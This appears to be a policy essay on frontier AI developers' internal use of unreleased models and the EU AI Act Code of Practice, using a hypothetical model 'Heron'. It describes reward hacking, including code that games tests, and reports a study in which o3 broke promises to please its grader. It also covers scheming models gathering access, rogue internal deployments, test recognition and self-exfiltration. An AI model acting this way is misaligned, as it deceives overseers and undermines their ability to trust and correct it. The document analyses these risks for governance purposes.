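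In January 2025 METR made internal use one of its main concerns in its post *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*. Most companies' safety policies then relied on tests before release. METR thought this made sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers. A powerful model can endanger other people before its release, because thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or AI agents may pursue goals that nobody gave them. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories have to secure long before anyone makes a product from them.

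The comparison works better for theft than for accidents, since a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. But METR is right that training is hard to undo. A company can close its API quickly, but thieves can still steal the weights until the company deletes them, which few companies would want to do after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

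In reinforcement learning, the developer gives Heron a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can reward only what it can check. For example, the task might be to repair a program, with the grader running ten tests on the result. Heron can get full marks by fixing the fault, or by writing code that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected answers while the program stays broken.

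Suppose Heron cheats in this way in one attempt out of five. Cheating passes the tests 90% of the time and honest work 60%, so the average pass rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share of cheating in the next round will be

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%.

After ten rounds it would be about 94%, although nobody had asked for it.

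Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how the average level of a trait changes. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the equation also works for language models, with reward in place of reproductive success. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems, rewarded only correct answers, and tracked features of its internal activity that the reward did not measure. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally grew stronger and the others grew weaker, until they levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps. The equation closely predicted the total change. The features had nothing to do with cheating, but the experiment shows that training can spread a trait that the reward does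 not measure.

Variety in training makes narrow tricks less useful, because a trick that fools one grader will fail with another, but it may also favour the more general strategy of working out what each grader wants and supplying it. If a million attempts are spread over 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward, while thinking about the grader can earn one in all million. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, even when it is very rare at the start. If this holds for real models, developers have an awkward choice, since they also use variety to make models more capable.

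### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Reward-seeking is difficult to test for because a model that seeks reward and one that follows its developer's intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor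 to be honest.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the instructions, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested. They had seen models recognise tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
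|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought honesty would earn the reward, so it was evidently able to keep it. Its 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so breaking the promise was its normal behaviour on this task. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed that behaviour.

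In a second set of tests, the researchers invented preferences about programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, and assigned them to graders, users and developers in various pairs. Over the training run, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with another party's. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. This is evidence against the explanation that longer training simply makes a model more likely to accept claims in documents.

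Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. The ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

These results do not show that the o3 customers used would break its promises, because the tested versions had no safety training. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty, and the later version of o3 would appear honest in either case. Shevlane and colleagues warned of a related danger in 2023: if developers discard every training method whose models fail the safety tests, they may end up selecting methods whose models are good at passing them.

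No user or deployer could find this out. The hospital's recruiter in Rotterdam sees rankings. Heron might produce excellent ones because it aims to rank nurses well or because good rankings have always earned high scores. To tell the difference, she would need to retrain two copies of Heron on opposite documents. To see how the tendency had grown, she would need saved versions from the training run, which developers rarely share. With published weights, an outside laboratory could do the retraining, as the gpt-oss test shows, but it could not go back and stop the original training run.

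Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to matter most where nobody is checking or where the checker is easily fooled. The developer's own use of its models might be one such case.

### Unfinished models at work

Training and internal use overlap. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. During late-stage training, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of the model for provisional use, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". An employee may therefore be relying on a model that the company has not finished training or testing.

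A developer's staff can use a model months before customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Releasing a model sooner limits how long the company can use an ability that nobody else knows about, but it also leaves less time to find problems before customers get the model.

Internal use is risky because it combines fewer safeguards with wider permissions, especially when the model can change the code that trains its successor. Suppose an engineer in California asks Heron to speed up the program that filters training data for Heron 2. Heron makes the program faster, but because of a mistake or a flawed behavior learned in training, the new version lets some corrupted data through. A colleague reviews the change with Heron's help and approves it. Every customer of Heron 2 then gets a model trained on that data, and the recruiter in Rotterdam cannot trace a strange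 ranking back to a code change at another company.

Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, were more worried about a model that does such things on purpose. They call an AI system "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly gave a scheming model the job of building its successor, or of doing safety research on that successor, the model could gather access and computing power through its ordinary work, without needing to break out.

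METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment that would run unnoticed on the company's own machines. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI.

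METR concluded that the models plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. The assessment covered models from between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and the companies have built stronger ones since, so the finding about robustness is more likely to be out of date than the finding that the models plausibly had all three.

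METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR contested relatively few of these cuts because it needed good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the conclusion. However, the companies had no right to veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also assessed whole companies over a period, so it could examine models that no customer had seen, whereas a test at release would have come too late.

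### AI that does AI research

Most work on AI consists of writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results, all of which an AI agent can help with. Many researchers fear that this will create a feedback loop:

1. Heron's developer gives it to its researchers, who use it to write code and run experiments.
2. The researchers can now try more ideas in a month.
3. Some of the ideas make training more efficient, so the same chips produce a better model.
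4. The developer trains Heron 2 with these improvements and gives it to the researchers before anyone else.
5. Heron 2 helps them more than Heron did, so the next round takes less time.

If the first round took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, five rounds would take about 40 months instead of 60. Much steeper acceleration is conceivable, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months.

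Two things slow the loop down. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI cannot produce chips by reasoning alone. Good ideas also get harder to find once people have used the easy ones. Each round of the loop is shorter than the last only if the new model speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. People who disagree about the danger often disagree about whether this will happen.

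The companies already use AI for much of their programming. Stix and colleagues report that Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. By 2026, the share was about half. At Anthropic, the average contributor's code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model of the relationship in July 2026. In a simple case of it, where researchers can partly make up for slow progress on other work by writing more code,

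speed-up of research = (speed-up of coding)ᵇ,

where *b* is the share of working time that coding took up before AI. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, an eightfold speed-up makes the research √8 ≈ 2.8 times as fast. If it took a third, the research is only twice as fast.

The result would be lower still if every advance needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to try. A researcher who used to spend half her time coding could then at most double her output, even if coding took no time. She would also have no use for eight times as much code, so Anthropic's figure suggests that the amount of other work is not so strictly fixed, or that much of the new code is surplus. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

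### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Better evidence came in November 2026, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, chips and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

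The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Models also improve most easily on tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model improves through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the labour speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of that figure:

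2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the present figure is higher, at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Because the calculation squares its starting number, a small change in that number changes the answer a lot. If methods were arriving only 1.4 times as fast, the same reasoning would give a labour speed-up of about two. The staff reports are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and even if the lower figures are right, the company's product is helping to build its successor.

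In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A regulator that waited for releases would therefore measure the acceleration late, and the hospital in Rotterdam could not measure it at all.

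Faster research could produce better medicines or better safety methods, but it could also weaken oversight. People would have less time to examine each model before it starts work on the next, and would rely more on AI to examine it. If Heron had learned to please graders, it would be a poor choice to grade Heron 2.

### A few people with the strongest model

The same feedback could concentrate power. Stix and colleagues describe a race in which the leading company's own models are the best AI researchers, so it pulls further ahead. That company might also stop selling its best model, since every customer with access could be a competitor. In their worst case, a small group gains economic or political power that democratic institutions do not notice and cannot check.

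METR's concern about misuse by employees does not depend on runaway feedback. Some employees may have ideological or practical reasons to misuse a model, and METR thought society would probably not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use a very powerful one. It gave the example of companies that had image generators without safeguards, which could produce photorealistic pictures of almost any scene. If only the company knows this is possible, other people may believe a shocking photograph that they could otherwise have treated with suspicion.

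So far, several developers have models of similar ability, and the best open models follow within months. Developers also need revenue to pay for their chips, which makes it expensive to withhold a good product. These are strong reasons to doubt that any company could secretly build a large lead today, but they depend on leads staying short. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in two months as it used to make in four.

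### Staff, logs and the developer's own interest

Defenders of lighter rules can argue that internal use is easier to oversee than public use. Heron's internal users are trained employees under contract. The developer can log everything they and their agents do, read the model's written reasoning, and withdraw a permission at once. It also understands the model better than any customer does, and the recruiter in Rotterdam has none of these advantages.

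METR relied on some of these advantages, since it could read the models' reasoning only because the companies recorded it. But they help only if somebody uses them in time. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents, for example, checked their actions only afterwards. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor as another kind of grader, so a reward-seeking model may seek the monitor's approval. Such a model will behave well wherever it believes it is monitored, so clean logs would be weaker evidence than they seem.

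Engineers who benefit from a fast agent are not the best people to decide when to slow it down, so Stix and colleagues recommend a dedicated team to supervise internal systems and a separate board to oversee decisions about their use. They would also give each employee only the access their job requires.

A second defence is that developers already have good reason to be careful, because they would suffer much of the damage themselves. If Heron deletes a week of research or corrupts the training code for Heron 2, the Californian company loses time and money. This is probably why companies monitor their agents before any law requires it. That incentive is a good argument against detailed rules for ordinary breakdowns.

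A developer's incentive to prevent harm is much weaker when the harm falls mostly on others. If criminals steal the Heron model and use it to attack hospitals, the developer loses a valuable secret but does not bear the hospitals' loss of their records. A close competitor weakens the incentive further, because a company that pauses for a month bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone.

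In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, a self-assessment of the risks of automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

The public version of the next report, in August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A twofold speedup is part of the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

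METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the private figures, but the public learned how close the number was only because an outsider had read both versions.

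### What early rules would cost research

Rules that apply before release could also burden research, much of which is harmless. A doctoral student who trains a small model to study protein folding should not need a permit, and an engineer testing a new training method may discard it the same day. Requiring paperwork for every experiment would slow science without making anyone safer. It would also hinder safety researchers, who often need models without safeguards or models deliberately trained to misbehave.

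The proposals discussed here are narrower than that. Stix and colleagues restrict theirs to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, which only a few companies can build. METR asked, at a minimum, for tests of dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, so a few engineers could still run a brief trial first. Pausing a large training run is more expensive, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that a well-run company can plan for it by having other projects ready to use the chips. There is dispute over how far the AI Act's research exemption already protects such work.

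Disclosure can help other developers move faster, a risk that is harder to avoid. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sound as far as it goes, because publishing methods for faster AI research would intensify the race that worries METR, though Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in giving it. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a company might hurry its own release after learning of a rival's test results.

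Confidential reporting to a public authority would avoid some of these problems. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers share information about the abilities and safety measures of their internal systems with selected government agencies. Rivals would learn nothing from such a report unless it leaked, and the authority could ask for the figures behind a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2".

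Short tests may not find much. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did not reveal the model's most concerning behaviour, and a rule requiring only a short test beforehand would not have caught it either. Continuous monitoring costs more, but most of that cost would fall on the few companies that run millions of such agents, and they already keep the logs.

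## July 2025: What the Code of Practice asks of providers before and after release

The Code of Practice supplies much of the detail that Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security concerns Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described that chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

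Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code should need less paperwork to show that it complies with the law. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. But the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states in its opening objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

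### When a model's life begins

Signatories promise to manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The European Commission's guidelines, not the chapter itself, define the lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, so smaller trial runs beforehand do not count. Later work on Heron is part of the same lifecycle, even if someone else does it on the developer's behalf.

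The Commission took this broad view because developers merge, compress and distil models so freely that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. One advantage is that a developer cannot treat each training snapshot as a new model with no history. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from the start of pre-training, although lawyers disagree about whether this applies to a model that its developer never releases.

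The word "continuously" allows very different levels of effort. The Commission accepts ongoing measures combined with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the Code, this means light tests at points the developer chooses and a full assessment at least before release.

### A calendar for Heron

Suppose Heron is the Californian developer's first model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has signed the chapter. On 1 March 2027 its engineers work out that training will take 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Pre-training starts on 1 April and lasts twelve weeks. Staff begin working with an unfinished version in August, and the developer releases Heron in the EU on 15 November. It then has these deadlines:

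| Latest date | What the developer must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notify the Commission that Heron will pass the threshold | Two weeks after it knows |
| 12 April 2027 | Confirm its Safety and Security Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 19 April 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirming it |
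| 15 November 2027 | Complete the full risk assessment and give the AI Office a Model Report | By release |
| 6 December 2027 | Hand in the complete Model Report, if the AI Office has accepted an interim one | 15 business days after release |
| 15 May 2028 | Send an updated Model Report | Six months after the first, for its most capable models |

Both deadlines for the Framework apply, but the one tied to release comes first only if a developer releases its model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. That could happen if the developer expected to stay below the threshold and passed it late in post-training. For Heron, the four-week deadline falls eleven days after pre-training begins, so the developer may start the run before it has finished writing down how it will manage the risks.

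The table has no entry between 19 April and 15 November. During those almost seven months, the developer trains Heron and gives it to staff, but owes the AI Office nothing unless a serious incident occurs or the developer changes its Framework. The AI Office can ask for information, but it would need some idea of what to ask about.

### The Framework

The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk across the models it is developing, selling or using. In it, the company has to name the points at which it will run light tests, the risk levels it distinguishes, the safeguards it will need at each level, and the people responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether the company goes ahead with a model, it has to explain how. A sample Framework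 by METR (2025) covers the main items, with risk levels, safeguards for each level, and estimates of when the developer may reach the next one.

The Code calls the levels "systemic risk tiers" and requires companies to define them by what a model can do. For loss of control, Heron's developer might set the first tier at the ability to do a day's programming without help, and the second at the ability to slip a harmful change past human reviewers. The tiers have to be measurable, so the developer needs a test for each. At least one tier must be above any that Heron has reached.

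The developer decides where the tiers lie. A competitor could choose the same two tiers but require strict safeguards only at the second, and both Frameworks would still have tiers. A reasonable argument for this freedom is that researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough, and a list that experts fixed in July 2025 would already look dated. The developer also has to justify its choice to the AI Office, which can compare Frameworks. But a developer whose product is nearly ready has an interest in choosing tiers that won't delay it.

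The same applies to the safety margin, which the developer must add because tests can underrate a model, models can improve after testing, and people find ways around safeguards. Suppose the second tier starts at a success rate of 50% on a set of sabotage tests, and Heron scores 38%. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the developer treats the score as

38 + 10 = 48%,

and Heron stays below the tier. With a margin of 15 points the figure is 53%, and Heron needs the stricter safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and gives no number.

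Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for managing risk within a company. The Code presumes that a large company has divided this responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management and at least one senior executive who supports and monitors it has no responsibility for research or products. That separation partly addresses the worry that engineers who benefit from a fast agent will decide whether to slow it down. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

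The developer must review the Framework every twelve months from release, or sooner if something such as a near miss gives it reason to think the Framework no longer works.

### Light tests during training

The Framework's trigger points may depend on time, computing power, the stage of development, who has access to the model, or which tools it can use. Heron's developer might decide to test after every 10²⁵ operations. It would then test three times during pre-training, and if the run proceeds at an even pace, the longest interval between tests is

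10²⁵ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 26% of the run,

or about three weeks. Alternatively, it could test at 10²⁴ operations and each time the total doubles. This gives six tests, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 × 10²⁴ operations, which looks more careful. But the last two are 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations apart, or 42% of the run, so for five weeks nobody would test Heron at all. The gap would also come late, when Heron is most capable. A developer could probably defend either schedule.

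The tests can be automatic and do not have to meet the standards for the full assessment. That is sensible, since a month of expert testing could not be repeated every three weeks. If the results look bad, the developer has to examine the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment early.

The start of staff use in August and the day the developer lets Heron change the code that trains its successor would both be natural trigger points for testing. The Code lists user access and tools only as examples of possible triggers. A developer could leave both out of its Framework and use computing power alone to decide when to test, although it would have to justify that to the AI Office. A signatory can therefore adopt METR's request for tests before widespread internal use, but the Code does not require it.

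### Four risks that every signatory must consider

A signatory has to assess four risks whatever it thinks of its own model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples include concentration of power, so a developer should at least consider what might happen if only its own staff could use its best model. However, the developer decides whether Heron poses any of these additional risks. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it too named loss of human control among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement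 of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, loss of control can come from deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, or a model's "autonomously creating or improving AI models". An appendix lists possible sources of risk in more detail, including the abilities to automate AI research, recognise a test and evade human oversight.

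The same appendix lists the level of human oversight, for instance how independently a model works, as a source of risk. Oversight has a different role in Articles 14 and 26. The Rotterdam hospital must appoint a supervisor for its ranking tool, but nobody has to appoint one for Heron. If the developer lets Heron launch training runs with nobody watching, however, it should treat this as something that may raise the risk, and it may need other safeguards to compensate.

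The developer must write scenarios for every risk it identifies. One scenario might be that Heron weakens the filter for Heron 2's training data and a colleague approves the change. Based on this scenario, the developer would test whether Heron makes such changes and how often reviewers notice them.

### Whether to continue

Of the Code's measures, Measure 4.2 applies most directly to training and internal use. A signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. "Use" explicitly includes the signatory's own use. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding.

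If a light test in July put Heron in the second tier and the safeguards for that tier were not ready, the developer would have to add them and assess the risks again before training Heron further or giving it to staff in August. This duty would apply even if Heron had no customer or deployer, so it covers a gap that Article 26 leaves.

The Code's general rule is less strict in practice than it looks. The developer sets the tiers, runs the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, so whether it stops depends on its own judgement. The Code sets no date during training for a formal decision, because that decision is part of the full assessment, which is due at least before release. The specific responses listed in Measure 4.2 also suit a finished product better than an unfinished one. They include withholding a model from the market, restricting its licence and recalling it, but not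 halting a training run or withdrawing permissions from an internal agent. A developer can still take those last two steps, and the general rule may require them.

Commitment 5 covers safeguards on the model's behaviour, and Commitment 6 covers the security of its weights. Under Commitment 5, the developer may clean the training data, filter requests and answers, train Heron to refuse some tasks, or open it to vetted users first. The safeguards it chooses must be robust enough against people who try to break them, given how it plans to release the model. This requirement matters most for open weights, because refusals that people can easily train away would hardly count as robust.

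### The full assessment before release

In the autumn, the developer has to go through the whole process: identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable, add safeguards if it is not, and repeat. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

The tests must now be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so they can reveal behaviour nobody predicted. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as the misusers in the relevant scenario could. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. This requires suitable access, which may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards.

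They also need time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, so testing of Heron should start by 18 October. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the longer one applies to the full assessment, and a signatory could still give a model to its staff after a one-day check.

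Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions. The developer can proceed without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside evaluation if Heron is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. To claim this, the developer must find no materially different way for harm to occur, no meaningfully higher scores on relevant light benchmarks, and no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

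The exemption saves effort when a company releases a slightly smaller version of an older model. It is risky if the new model differs in a tendency that the benchmarks don't measure. The tests on o3 described earlier needed specially retrained copies to reveal how far the model had learned to satisfy its grader, and light benchmarks would probably have missed that.

Finally, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It may use numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount in euros, or words, such as "moderate" and "critical". Using words is more honest when there is little evidence, but it makes it difficult for the AI Office to compare two companies.

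### What the Model Report reveals about internal use

The developer puts the results in a Model Report and gives the AI Office access to it by the time of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can examine some of Heron's behaviour directly.

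Two parts of the report cover the developer's own use of AI. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", so Heron's developer would have to disclose that Heron has been writing and reviewing code for Heron 2. Under Measure 7.3, the report must outline the techniques the developer intends to use to develop Heron further over the next six months, including the use of other AI models, and explain how more advanced models may differ from the developer's current ones.

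Measure 7.5 also asks providers to report anything that materially changes the wider risks. Its examples include new ways of improving models and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Together, the AI Office could learn a good deal from these rules that outsiders now mostly guess at. However, the outline of future plans only has to be "high-level", so a company could write a paragraph that commits it to very little.

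The larger weakness is that the report comes late. Staff start using Heron in August, but the AI Office doesn't read about that use until November, or December if it accepts an interim report. The interim report needs only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the wider risks, so the description of internal use can come later. If Heron corrupted the training code for Heron 2 in September, the report would arrive too late to prevent it, although it might help the AI Office ask better questions about Heron 2. If the developer postponed the release by six months, the report would also come six months later, while staff kept using the model.

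The AI Office also depends heavily on what the company tells it. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Outside evaluators and raw samples provide a partial check, but five samples from a test with thousands of attempts will rarely include the unusual one. However, the Code requires the developer to add any record that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

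Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

### Changes after release

Once Heron is on sale, the developer must collect information about its behavior from sources such as user feedback, reports of misuse and outside research. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless Heron qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and its disclosure policy normally may not let it block their findings for more than 30 business days.

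Measure 7.6 requires a new Model Report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. This could happen because:

- one of the conditions it named in advance has come about;
- Heron's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially;
- people use Heron, or build it into systems, in materially different ways;
- Heron or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
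- new research has cast serious doubt on the earlier tests.

Including near misses is valuable because the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes them. If Heron broke out of a sandbox in January 2028 and engineers stopped it in time, the developer might not have to file an incident report, but it could still have to reconsider whether Heron was safe enough and tell the AI Office the result.

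Suppose the developer also wants to let Heron launch large computing jobs on its own. If the developer offers this ability to customers and the change is material, it has to finish the new assessment and report first. If it offers the ability only to its own staff, the report has to follow within "a reasonable amount of time". The internal use gets the looser deadline even though it may well be riskier, since the staff version could launch training runs for Heron 2. Measure 4.2 still forbids the developer to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but the AI Office may learn of the change only afterwards.

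The developer also decides which changes count as material. Having a thousand agents rewrite the company's training code clearly counts, unlike having one engineer try Heron on a new kind of task. Many companies will move from the single engineer to the thousand agents in small steps, none of which looks important enough to report.

The six-monthly update is a partial remedy. Heron's developer must send one by 15 May 2028 even if nobody has noticed a large change, so the update should include gradual changes. But the developer need not send one if Heron's abilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. If Heron 2 is due on 1 June, the AI Office will have to wait for the report on Heron 2. Six months is also a long interval at a company where progress has doubled in pace.

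### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 does not depend on a release. It requires signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, with a first report due soon after they become aware that their model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
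| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the Code, a developer has to report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even indirectly, so it can't wait for proof of exactly what the model did. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the known chain of events and the developer's response, and it must note any missing facts. The developer sends it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

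If criminals use Heron to break into the Rotterdam hospital's network and the developer learns on 2 February 2028 that Heron was involved, the developer must report the incident by 7 February. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must report again by 6 March and then at least every four weeks. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 March, it must submit a final report by 19 May that analyses the causes, including the inputs people gave Heron and any safeguards that failed.

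The hospital would probably notice the break-in first, but it might have no idea that the criminals had used Heron. The Code therefore requires the developer to look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research papers, and to make it easier for other companies and users to report them. Signatories also accept that they cannot reconstruct an incident properly unless they were already collecting information, such as logs, before it happened. They have to keep the documentation for at least five years.

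A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to send one. They may still hesitate when only their own staff know what happened, as may be the case when an agent damages a safety experiment inside the developer's network. A break-in at a hospital is different because it leaves a victim who can complain.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the signatories that is meant to keep their interpretations of the Code consistent.

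The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter may never apply to many of the smaller signatories, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much it achieves. It matters more that most of the leading American developers have accepted the chapter, including those whose internal use of AI has caused the most concern.

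Meta, the main American exception, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and goes far beyond the scope of the Act. The complaint about scope has some basis, since signatories take on requirements that Article 55 does not mention, including outside evaluators, 20 days of testing and six-monthly reports. But Article 55 is worded so generally that any usable code would have to add such details. None of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models had signed either.

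A company that has not signed the Code has not committed to using trigger points or to describing how its models help build their successors, so the AI Office would have to derive these duties from the Act's general wording.

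## 2025–2026: Does the AI Act cover a model that is never released?

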